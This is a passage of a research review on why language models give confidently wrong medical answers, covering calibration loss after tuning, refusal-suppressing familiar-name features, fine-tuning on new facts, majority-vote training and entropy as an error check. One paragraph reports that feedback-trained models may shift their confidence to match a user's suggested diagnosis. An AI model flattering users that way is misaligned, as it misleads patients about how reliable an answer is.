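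This accounts for guessing, but a confident error also requires the model to make the same guess repeatedly. Right-or-wrong scoring favours that too. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to three diagnoses, and these match the real chances. If it samples its answers from those probabilities, it is right 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5% of the time. If it always names the first diagnosis, it is right 40% of the time. Training that rewards right answers will therefore push the entropy of its answers from 1.56 bits towards zero, even though the model has learned nothing new about the patient.

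Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward a single answer only when one guess is better than the others. If eight doses are equally likely, the model is right one time in eight on average, whether it varies its answer or repeats the same one. Reinforcement learning should therefore concentrate the model's answers much more when a common alternative competes with the missing fact than when there is no such alternative.

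Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is three points at a threshold of 75%. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns it p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried such instructions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 questions from SimpleQA. The models declined more questions as the threshold rose, so they could partly identify questions they were likely to get wrong. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four had negative scores, which were worse than if they had declined every question. A negative score at the 75% threshold means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model gave were right.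 The researchers used default settings and did not tune the models for this kind of test.

### What later training does to calibration

OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards, in measurements that Kalai and colleagues reproduce. Researchers have since found the same change in many open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 disciplines. The right-hand column for each measure shows the tuned model in its usual chat format.

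| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, pretrained | ECE, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

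Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.158 on average, and the chat format accounted for only about 0.027 of that. In all three families, the increase was smaller for the larger model, so calibration may worsen less in the biggest commercial systems.

Models also reported more confidence in an answer when the chat format presented it as their own than when a user supplied the same answer. The difference averaged 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage, and 27 points when they chose from phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". Asking a chatbot whether it is sure of its diagnosis is therefore likely to produce too much reassurance.

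The same problem appears when models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) took answers from instruction-tuned models and measured how probable each answer was according to the tuned model and the pretrained model it came from. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.173 by its own probabilities and 0.031 by those of the pretrained version. The answers were identical, so tuning had changed the confidence attached to them. On Natural Questions, the figures were 0.453 and 0.246, so pretrained models aren't always well calibrated either. Tan and colleagues also tested Olmo 2, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training, and found that every stage after pretraining harmed calibration.

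The usual training penalty, rather than the choice of tuning data, seems to explain why tuning harms calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports overconfidence in models tuned on different datasets, and *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found worse calibration in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data. If a small dataset gives one answer to each question, the penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on that answer, and a model can come close to this by memorising the examples. Label smoothing, which reserves a little of the target probability for the other tokens, reduced calibration error in all the tested models with almost no effect on accuracy.

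Human-feedback training may make answers more confident in other ways. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise two explanations from earlier work. One is that the programs that score answers during training give higher scores to confident wording, whether or not the content is right. The other is that optimising for the preferred answer lowers the probability of alternatives that could be correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that models trained this way may adjust their confidence to suit the user's beliefs, so a patient who suggests a diagnosis could make the model more confident in it.

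A model that answers one wording of a question consistently may still answer differently when the question is reworded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrasing than the pretrained version. Repeating the same prompt can therefore make a tuned model look more certain than rewording it would.

Developers may be able to make a model useful without making it confidently wrong. Besides using label smoothing, they can change the reward. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which right answers earn extra reward for agreeing with the other sampled answers, and wrong answers earn it for disagreeing. This favors varied answers when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

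### Familiar names and the decision to answer

Further training also teaches models to decline some questions, and researchers have found part of the mechanism. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched Gemma 2, an open model from Google, for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Some features were active when a prompt named an athlete, film, city or song that the model could answer questions about, and others were active when the name was unfamiliar. When the researchers strengthened a familiar-name feature, the chat version of Gemma 2 invented details about unknown people instead of declining. Strengthening an unfamiliar-name feature made it decline questions it could normally answer.

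*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a refusal are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he had no part in writing, probably because his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model couldn't recall his papers. The researchers also artificially activated the familiar-name features for Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. The model then answered fairly consistently that Batkin played chess.

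Patterns in the training text can also make a model less likely to refuse. Wang and colleagues trained their small models to say "I don't know" about people who weren't in that text. As they strengthened the link between surnames and attributes, the models declined fewer questions about unknown people and recalled less about known ones. Models with up to a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

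In medicine, this mechanism would pose the greatest risk for diseases with familiar names but poorly known details. A chatbot might decline to answer a question about a syndrome absent from its training data, yet answer one about a rare complication of Marfan syndrome, a well-known inherited disorder of connective tissue. This would fit Cheang and colleagues' finding that errors are harder to detect when a model has learned something about the subject. But a suppressed refusal explains only why the model answers, not whether its answers agree. That depends on the competing facts and on how training has shaped the probabilities. The chess example suggests that the answers can agree, but it is a single invented case and the researchers didn't report its entropy.

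### Evidence from medicine

The experiments on overshadowing, surnames and familiar names used no medical questions, so applying their results to medicine is an extrapolation. The calibration results are slightly more relevant because MMLU includes some medical subjects, but the averages also cover subjects such as law and physics. Some medical errors do look like overshadowing, including the repeated pneumonia diagnosis and the nine faults in which models identified clues to relapsing polychondritis but still preferred a common disease. Neither study measured how often the competing diagnoses appeared in the training text, which would be necessary to show that frequency was the cause.

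*MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating what a model knows about rare diseases from how it uses that knowledge. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 how likely each symptom was in each of 18 diseases and used its answers to simulate 50 patients. GPT-5.4 then questioned the patients as their doctor. Its score, which combined the accuracy of its diagnoses with the share of patients for whom it gave a diagnosis, was 95 out of 100 for common diseases and 75 for rare ones. A separate program that applied probability theory to the same symptom probabilities, and used a small language model to handle the conversation, scored 83 and 84. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested in the same way with its own symptom probabilities, scored 88 and 79.

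GPT-5.4 had supplied the symptom probabilities itself, so its lower score on rare diseases is probably not due to a simple lack of knowledge. Kesmen and colleagues attribute it to the greater frequency of common diseases in the model's training text. But the score would also be lower if the model declined to diagnose more of the rare cases, which would be the opposite of a confident error. The study doesn't report entropy, which might have distinguished between these explanations.

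The paper's second test, with 50 simulated patients from a public dataset, supports the explanation less well. GPT-5.4's first diagnosis was right for 55% of patients with common diseases, 71% of those with moderately common ones and 54% of those with rare ones. The paper says that the model's performance "degrades sharply on rare diseases", but its accuracy was only one percentage point lower for rare diseases than for common ones.

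Because the probability program's starting probabilities are explicit, Kesmen and colleagues could also directly test how a disease's frequency affects its diagnosis. When they replaced the diseases' real frequencies with equal starting probabilities, the program correctly diagnosed two more of the 13 patients with rare diseases and two fewer of the 17 with moderately common ones. Its accuracy stayed at 70% both on common diseases and overall.

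## What medical training does to confidence

Fine-tuning a model on specialist text is the obvious way to fill gaps in its specialist knowledge, and *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* cites research that found this necessary for clinical tasks. The training could reduce confident errors by filling those gaps, but it could also cause new ones by teaching the model to answer every question of a certain type, even when it lacks the facts.

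### Fine-tuning on facts new to the model

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S model and short questions about people, places and works. They collected 170 answers to each question and classed the fact as unknown if none was right, as happened with 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally sized sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

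The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped after 5–10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all and had become worse at recalling things it used to know. In the most extreme case, training only on unknown facts, accuracy on the best-known facts was 95.6% at the early stop and 55.8% at the end. A linear equation fits the overall results fairly well:

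accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / size of set) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / size of set)

If the model doesn't already know half of the fine-tuning set, learning that half lowers its accuracy by about four percentage points. Accuracy also fell on types of question that weren't in the fine-tuning set. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was learning to give answers without a basis in its own knowledge.

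They also tried replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions instead of all of them, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 43% to 62%. Wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 43% to 36%.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 but explained it differently. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B to match invented places to countries. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes for names. Training on a million facts about the places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while the same number of facts about the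 coded places lowered it by at most four. If the model were just learning to answer without knowledge, both sets should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

Kaplan and colleagues attribute the loss of old facts to interference between similar names. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its answer for Milan also shifts towards Greece, because it represents the two names similarly. In their mathematical account, a stored fact is most at risk when it overlaps heavily with the new ones and the model only slightly favours the right answer over the alternatives. Drug and disease names often resemble each other, and the model probably favours the right answer only slightly for rare facts, so medical fine-tuning might damage rare knowledge the most, although this extrapolates from place names. The loss is also largely avoidable. When the researchers penalised the model for departing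 from its earlier predictions, it learned nearly as many new facts and lost about 2 points of accuracy on old ones instead of 15.

These experiments concern facts that a model knew and then lost, while Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied questions a model could never answer. They proposed that a fine-tuned model guesses blindly on such questions, in proportions that match the answers to the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning set. When those answers were spread evenly over options A to D, Llama 2 7B's predictions on unfamiliar test questions approached an even spread, with an entropy near 2 bits. When half were B and half were C, the predictions approached that split, with an entropy near 1 bit.

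Fine-tuning can train a model to answer questions outside its knowledge and still leave its entropy high. The entropy depends on the mix of answers in the fine-tuning set. Suppose the set contains 100 case histories whose details the model can't use to predict the diagnosis. If 90 have the answer "pneumonia" and ten have "Legionnaires' disease", the best blind guess gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9, and the entropy is only 0.47 bits. If each case had a different rare diagnosis, the best blind guess would be spread evenly over all 100, with an entropy of 6.6 bits.

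In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) examined confidence more directly by training a very small model from scratch on invented biographies. The model confidently predicted wrong details about people who weren't in its training data, although it was less confident than about people who were. A well-calibrated model would have given each possible birthplace, for example, a probability equal to its overall frequency. The overconfidence appeared as soon as the model began to learn about individuals, so it doesn't require fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones.

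The harm may be greatest when a whole type of knowledge is new, as it could be when a model is first trained on a narrow specialty. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on four types of fact about invented people, such as the university each attended. When every fact of one type was new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The model also paid less attention to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding words, much as in knowledge overshadowing. Adding a small amount of already known material late in training largely reversed the effect. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention stayed stable in their model and attributed the lost accuracy to overwritten memories, so the mechanism is unsettled.

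The closest medical test comes from *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which fine-tuned three models on descriptions of 500 medical terms and asked them to describe 100 others. The table shows the percentage of the models' claims that the terms' Wikipedia articles supported.

| Text used for fine-tuning | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.6 | 43.6 | 33.2 |
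| Wikipedia articles | 56.8 | 44.1 | 48.9 |
| The model's own claims, if Wikipedia supported them | 60.9 | 54.6 | 57.9 |
| The model's own claims, if its internal activity marked them as true | 68.8 | 60.7 | 65.1 |

Training on correct reference text helped two of the three models, but all three did better after training on claims they had produced themselves, even though more of those claims were false. Part of the improvement over the first row comes from shorter descriptions. Mistral made 66 claims per description before training and about nine after training on the articles, and a short description can be limited to the safest facts.

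Results like these have led researchers to recommend fine-tuning models mainly on questions they already answer correctly. This could protect a model's accuracy but make it more overconfident. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) links poor calibration after fine-tuning to the model's prior knowledge. More training on answers that a model already gets right adds little knowledge and may mainly raise its confidence.

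### Medical models against general ones

*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B, which is Gemma with additional medical training. It also tested two general Qwen models. The models answered 1,552 four-option questions from eight years of the MIR, the exam that Spanish doctors sit to compete for specialist training posts. They answered in Spanish without writing out any reasoning, and the study measured their confidence as the probability they gave to the option they chose.

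| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | AUROC of confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 75.8% | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.5% | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.6% | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 0.91 | 0.76 |

All four models were badly overconfident. Gemma's mean confidence of 0.99 means its average entropy was at most about 0.1 bits, out of a possible 2. On score alone, Gemma would have ranked around 1,600th in the country in 2023, with 43 of the 45 specialties still available.

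Medical training lowered MedGemma's confidence by about five percentage points and its accuracy by about two. The expected calibration error (ECE) therefore improved slightly, by 0.026, but the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was practically unchanged. For example, if a model gives its right answers a confidence of 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.97, subtracting 0.05 from both improves the calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged.

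The loss of accuracy is less certain than the unchanged ranking. On the most recent exam, held after all four models had come out, MedGemma got 77.8% right and Gemma 76.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study also covers only one pair of models in one language. Its questions covered the general medical curriculum, so it doesn't show whether MedGemma knows more about rare diseases.

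An AUROC of 0.80 means that confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but users could not read it as the probability of being right. Nearly every confidence group below 0.9 was right less than half the time. The exam's scoring gives a model no reason to leave low-confidence questions blank. A right answer gains three points and a wrong one loses one, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 25%, and even the least confident tenth of each model's answers was right 30–45% of the time. The stakes in a clinic may be closer to the 90% threshold that Kalai and colleagues tried, at which a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a right one gains.

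Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also asked the models to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each option, and had a larger model compare the reasons with doctors' commentaries. In 15% of MedGemma's right answers and 13% of Gemma's, at least one wrong option was rejected for a bad reason. For example, MedGemma ruled out pulmonary fibrosis because it supposedly isn't associated with finger clubbing, although it is a classic cause. Confidence was no lower for these answers. The larger model made some grading mistakes, which inflate the percentages.

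Other comparisons suggest that medical training can also increase overconfidence. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama, was less accurate than the general version on two tests of medical jargon, and its high-confidence answers were wrong more often than their confidence implied. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.44 for LLaVA-1.5-med-7B on questions about medical images, against 0.28 for the general model Molmo-7B. The medical model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing. LLaVA-1.5-med-7B and Molmo-7B differ in more than their medical training, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between a model and its own medical version.

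Training aimed at confidence itself has worked better. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia questions to state its confidence more accurately. The model became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, even on medical questions, which weren't part of the training. Its accuracy hardly changed. The model evidently already had information about its likely errors and could learn to express it without more medical knowledge.

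### Low-confidence runs in biomedical text

Sparse knowledge does not always make models overconfident. In *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave low probabilities to text on subjects where its knowledge was sparse. They ran the model over published biomedical articles and recorded the probability it gave to each actual next token. They called a token low-confidence if this probability was less than half the median for the passage.

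They then compared two kinds of stretches, each 256 tokens long. In one, the low-confidence tokens were scattered, with no more than four in a row. In the other, they made up at least 30% of the stretch and included a run of at least 16. Names of biomedical entities, such as genes and drugs, accounted for 12.5% of the low-confidence tokens in the scattered stretches and 60.9% in the dense ones. The contrast was just as large in a set of articles in which experts had marked the biomedical concepts by hand, at 11.2% and 63.8%. In ordinary chat, the figures were 3.6% and 4.1%.

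Dense stretches made up 20.4% of the biomedical text and 2.9% of the chat, partly because of rare words. When Tang and colleagues matched the texts for word frequency and word length in tokens, the difference between biomedical and general text shrank from 15.2 to 10.7 percentage points. These two factors therefore explain about 30% of the difference, and the rest may come from things like long chains of cause and effect.

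The finding counts against the simple claim that unfamiliar material produces high confidence. But it doesn't show that the model would be uncertain when answering a question, because Tang and colleagues measured the probability of the actual next token in the text, not entropy. Suppose the next word in an article is the name of a rare disease and the model gives it a probability of 0.05. The entropy is 4.3 bits if the other 0.95 is spread evenly over 19 alternatives, but only 0.29 bits if it is all on one common disease. This test counts both cases as low confidence, although the model is really uncertain only in the first.

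A model also seldom enters such a passage when it writes its own answer. If the median probability is 0.8, a low-confidence token has a probability below 0.4, and the model has less than one chance in two million of generating a given run of 16 such tokens. For a run of 16 tokens at the median, the probability is about 3%. The model will nearly always write something more familiar, and once it has named a common disease, the words that usually follow are easy to predict. This would explain how a model can have low confidence on a specialist's text but high confidence on its own substitute for it. This is an inference, and testing it would require measuring entropy on the same subjects when the model reads and when it writes.

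Balanced Fine-Tuning, the training method that Tang and colleagues built on their finding, tries to make a model learn more from the dense runs. An earlier method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, weights each token by its probability, so it largely ignores anything the model finds unlikely. The new method divides that probability by the average for the surrounding text:

weight = probability of the token / average probability of nearby tokens (with a maximum of 1)

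A token with a probability of 0.10 gets a weight of 0.50 in a difficult passage where the average probability is 0.20, but only 0.115 in an easy one where the average is 0.87. The method also gives more weight to whole examples that contain a difficult passage. On a test of whether a drug raises, lowers or doesn't change the activity of a gene in cancer cells, the method's accuracy was 0.70, compared with 0.56 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.49 for the earlier method. Accuracy was 0.67 when only tokens in dense stretches got full weight and 0.57 when the same number of random tokens did, so the dense stretches seem to contain the useful material.

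Tang and colleagues warn that the method offers no protection in subjects where the model is overconfident, because such subjects would produce no dense runs. It might even make a confident error harder to correct. In a report on a patient with Legionnaires' disease that reads like any other pneumonia case until the diagnosis, only the first token of the diagnosis would be improbable, with a probability of, say, 0.01 in a passage that averages 0.87. Its weight would be about 0.01, so the model would learn very little from the one token that contradicts its prediction.

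### Training a model on its own majority vote

Medical answer keys are expensive, so some researchers have tried to train models without them. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers each question many times, and training rewards every answer that matches the majority. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, applied this to medical multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1-8B. The model's answers became much less varied. The average accuracy of single answers rose slightly, from 0.635 to 0.671 across four question sets, but the majority vote didn't become more accurate in the training runs they tracked.

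As with right-or-wrong scoring, single answers can improve without the model learning any medicine. Suppose the model answers two questions correctly in 60% of samples each and a third in only 30%, where most samples choose the same wrong option. If training makes every sample match the majority, average accuracy rises from 50% to 67%, but the majority vote is right on two of the three questions before and after. Entropy falls to zero on all three, which removes the disagreement that might have exposed the error on the third.

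The same method had worked well in mathematics, and the difference might simply be that medicine is harder. To test this, Fan and colleagues trained a model on competition mathematics problems in two formats, one with free answers and one with four options. They kept the problems, model and training procedure the same. Accuracy rose steadily with free answers, but with four options it rose at first and then collapsed.

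Wrong answers are more likely to coincide when there are only a few to choose from. Suppose a model answers a problem 32 times in free form. Eight answers agree on a wrong number, four are right, and the other 20 are wrong and all different. Training that rewards the most common answer wrongly rewards the eight and fails to reward the four, but it correctly gives nothing to the 20, so 62.5% of the rewards match what an answer key would have given. With four options, many of those 20 would land on the same wrong choice as the eight and earn a reward. Fan and colleagues measured how much scattered wrong answers protect the rewards from error by subtracting the accuracy of the majority answers from the accuracy of the rewards. The difference was 0.246 with free answers and 0.001 with four options.

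This shows that a small set of options is enough to cause the failure, even without medical difficulty. Missing knowledge may still contribute on the medical questions. The problem may also occur outside exams. A doctor's question has no printed options, but if only two or three diagnoses are plausible, wrong answers could coincide in much the same way, especially when one diagnosis is far more common than the others.

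Fan and colleagues' alternative, PROSE, rewards the reasoning instead of agreement. A second model, trained to judge medical reasoning, scores each step of an answer, and the reward is the lowest of those scores. PROSE reached an average accuracy of 0.740 over the four sets of questions, compared with 0.671 for majority-vote training. When the researchers rewarded the average score instead, a few good steps could make up for a bad one, so the reward climbed almost to its maximum while accuracy fell slightly below that of the untrained model.

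The approach depends on a good judge of medical reasoning. For Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model tested, using the judge to pick the best of 16 answers worked better on average than training with it. PROSE leaves fewer errors, but Fan and colleagues measured accuracy and not calibration, so the errors that remain could be just as unanimous.

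## How well entropy separates right from wrong in medical tests

Entropy separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well on multiple-choice medical exam questions. It is less reliable when a model must diagnose a patient without a list of options, and results on medical images conflict.

### Licensing exams

Some of the best results come from *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, which tested nine models on 2,522 questions from US licensing exams in mid-2024. Each model answered with one letter and a confidence score from 0 to 100, without giving its reasoning. The researchers recorded the letter's probability and found the cut-off that best separated each model's right answers from its wrong ones. The table shows seven of the nine models.

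| Model | AUROC of token probability | AUROC of stated confidence | Accuracy of answers above the token-probability cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.70 | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 94% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.76 | 0.56 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.56 | 78% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.71 | 0.51 | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 73% |

The entropy of the options separated right from wrong answers about as well as the probability of the chosen letter. Perplexity, which combines the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply, did worse. For Llama 3.1 70B, its AUROC was 0.77, probably because most of the reply was fixed wording with no medical content.

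Stated confidence was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones in most of these models. The typical confidence score was 90 or higher for every model, and GPT-3.5 gave a confidence above 98% for 91% of its wrong answers.

GPT-4o's results show what a good AUROC means in practice. The model got about 2,245 questions right and 277 wrong, and its best cut-off was a probability that rounds to 100%. About 1,770 right answers and 36 wrong ones were above that cut-off. A doctor who reviewed only the remaining answers would check 28% of the total and see 87% of the errors. These figures are slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same questions.

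Answering with a single letter makes the task unusually easy to score. The researchers warn that models that reason before answering will be harder to assess, because they reach a decision over many steps. The researchers had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their developers didn't provide token probabilities at the time.

### Specialties and question types

Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested whether entropy works equally well across medicine. They gave ten open models 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven specialties. Each model answered each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. They then computed semantic entropy from the options each model chose. At a temperature of 1, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 for Mistral-7B to 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and was above 0.80 for seven of the ten models.

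Llama-3.2-3B was the smallest and least accurate model, with 42% of its answers right, but its AUROC was 0.87. Llama-3.1-70B had the same AUROC with 78% right. This is evidence against the idea that ignorance usually produces confident errors, because the small model lacked a great deal of knowledge and its answers evidently varied when it didn't know the right one. Shuffling the options probably helped expose guessing, since a model that always guesses A will name a different diagnosis each time the order changes.

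Testoni and Calixto also collected 20 answers per question from three 70-billion-parameter models, using 870 questions from the six most common specialties. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent answer was wrong on 17.3% of these questions, but all 20 of its answers were wrong on only 4.6%, so at most about a quarter of its errors could have been unanimous. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the figures were 10.4% and 1.7%, so at most a sixth of its errors could have been unanimous.

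Results differed considerably between specialties. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.1, one of three OpenAI models the researchers tested separately. The last column is calculated from the accuracy and the number of questions.

| Specialty | Accuracy | AUROC of semantic entropy | Approximate number of wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical psychology | 94% | 0.95 | 6 or 7 |
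| Cardiology | 89% | 0.90 | 15 |
| Paediatrics | 90% | 0.84 | 15 |
| Gastroenterology | 90% | 0.75 | 14 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 93% | 0.71 | 25 |
| Speech-language pathology | 31% | 0.50 | 89 |

Most of these differences are based on very few errors. With 15 wrong answers, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by 0.07. The study therefore doesn't establish that entropy works better in cardiology than in gastroenterology.

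The result for speech-language pathology rests on many more errors, but the questions may be flawed. All ten open models got 27–35% of them right, compared with 25% for guessing, and the 70-billion-parameter models did hardly better than the 3-billion one. Llama-3.1-70B got 34% right here and 87–93% in the four other less common specialties. A faulty answer key would explain such uniformly low scores better than missing knowledge would. It would also explain the AUROC of 0.50, because a model's confidence can't predict which of its answers a faulty key will mark wrong.

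Models did best on definitions and worst on questions about procedures and operations, and entropy separated right answers from wrong ones less well on the harder types of question. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a version of Llama with extra medical training, was the most accurate model on procedures, with 72% right, but it had the worst calibration and AUROC on them.

### Medical images

Two studies tested entropy on VQA-RAD and SLAKE, two public sets of questions about X-rays and other scans, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *Uncertainty-Driven Expert Control*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 4.2-billion-parameter model on medical images and averaged the entropy over the tokens of each answer. This average had an AUROC above 0.8 on VQA-RAD, SLAKE and a third set about pathology slides. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested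 seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. Semantic entropy, which is computed from repeated answers to the same question, had an average AUROC of only 0.555.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers measured uncertainty. Liang and colleagues also tested repeated sampling on the yes-or-no questions in VQA-RAD, before training their model on that set. Agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.64, while token entropy reached 0.88 with the same model and questions. Sampling discards information when a model is nearly certain. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 on one question and 0.9999 on another, all ten samples will usually match on each question, so the sampled entropy will be zero for both. The token entropies are 0.08 and 0.0015 bits, so they can still rank the two answers.

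Wu and colleagues attribute the failure of sampling to "stable wrongness", in which a model repeats a wrong answer that doesn't depend on the image. To test this, they asked the same questions with the image removed, replaced by a black square or swapped for an unrelated medical image.

| Image | Accuracy | Average confidence | Same answer as with the real image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real image | 76% | 0.87 | – |
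| None | 54% | 0.79 | 60% |
| Black square | 54% | 0.79 | 57% |
| Unrelated medical image | 56% | 0.90 | 62% |

The confidence figures are the strongest part of this evidence. Without an image, the models were right barely more than half the time but gave their answers an average probability of 0.79. They were slightly more confident with the wrong image than with the right one.

The 57–62% agreement in the last column suggests that the image did affect many answers, because two unrelated sets of yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time. Wu and colleagues write that the models kept a large fraction of their original answers, but the result is less striking than they suggest, and it doesn't show that most errors came from ignoring the image.

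Sampled entropy would still be a poor safety check for these questions. A quarter of the models' answers were wrong. To keep errors among accepted answers to 5%, a clinic that ranked answers by sampled entropy could have accepted only 3.7% of all answers on average.

### Diagnosis without answer options

Removing the answer options makes a test more like a consultation. Ren and colleagues had Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 write free-text diagnoses for 171 synthetic patients from DDXPlus, 231 doctor-patient dialogues from MediTOD and 181 case reports from MedQA. They revealed each case in six stages, from a single exchange or sentence up to the full history, and compared 27 ways of measuring confidence.

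Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 for Llama-3.1 on the MedQA cases and 0.50 on DDXPlus. A hospital that validated an entropy check on exam-style reports could therefore find that it works no better than chance on conversations, even with the same model.

Ren and colleagues blame the weakness of token measures on long medical terms, such as "anticholinergic toxicity", and the weakness of sample agreement on the dominance of common diseases, such as flu. Both mechanisms are plausible, but examples can't show how often they occur. Long terms also appear in the MedQA cases, where token entropy worked fairly well, so they alone can't explain its failure on DDXPlus.

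On DDXPlus and MediTOD, stated confidence did better than it had on the licensing exams, and it separated right diagnoses from wrong ones better than token probabilities or sample agreement did. On MedQA, it did poorly and sample agreement did best. Neither kind of measure was reliably better, so the licensing-exam result shouldn't be taken as a general rule.

GPT-4.1's stated confidence also rose with its accuracy as more of the history was provided, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all three sets. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each compares only six stages, and both accuracy and confidence could rise with the length of the history even if stated confidence did not separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. On MedQA, stated confidence followed accuracy closely across the stages but identified individual errors poorly.

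Justified doubt about a correct answer also lowers a model's AUROC. Ren and colleagues describe a model that correctly diagnoses food poisoning in a patient with stomach pain and fever. The symptoms also fit appendicitis and a urinary tract infection, but a model with low confidence in the diagnosis gets a worse score than one that is sure of it.

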